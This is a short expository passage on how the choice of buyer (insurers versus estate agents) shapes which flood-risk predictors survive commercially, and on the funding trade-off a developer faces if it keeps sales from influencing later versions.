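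Selection also depends on who chooses the predictor. Insurers that pay for flood damage would lose money on one that understates the risk, so they would select against the predictor that estate agents like and might favour one that exaggerates the risk. The developer could prevent sales from influencing the next version at all, but would then need enough money to keep improving a predictor that customers liked less than its rivals.
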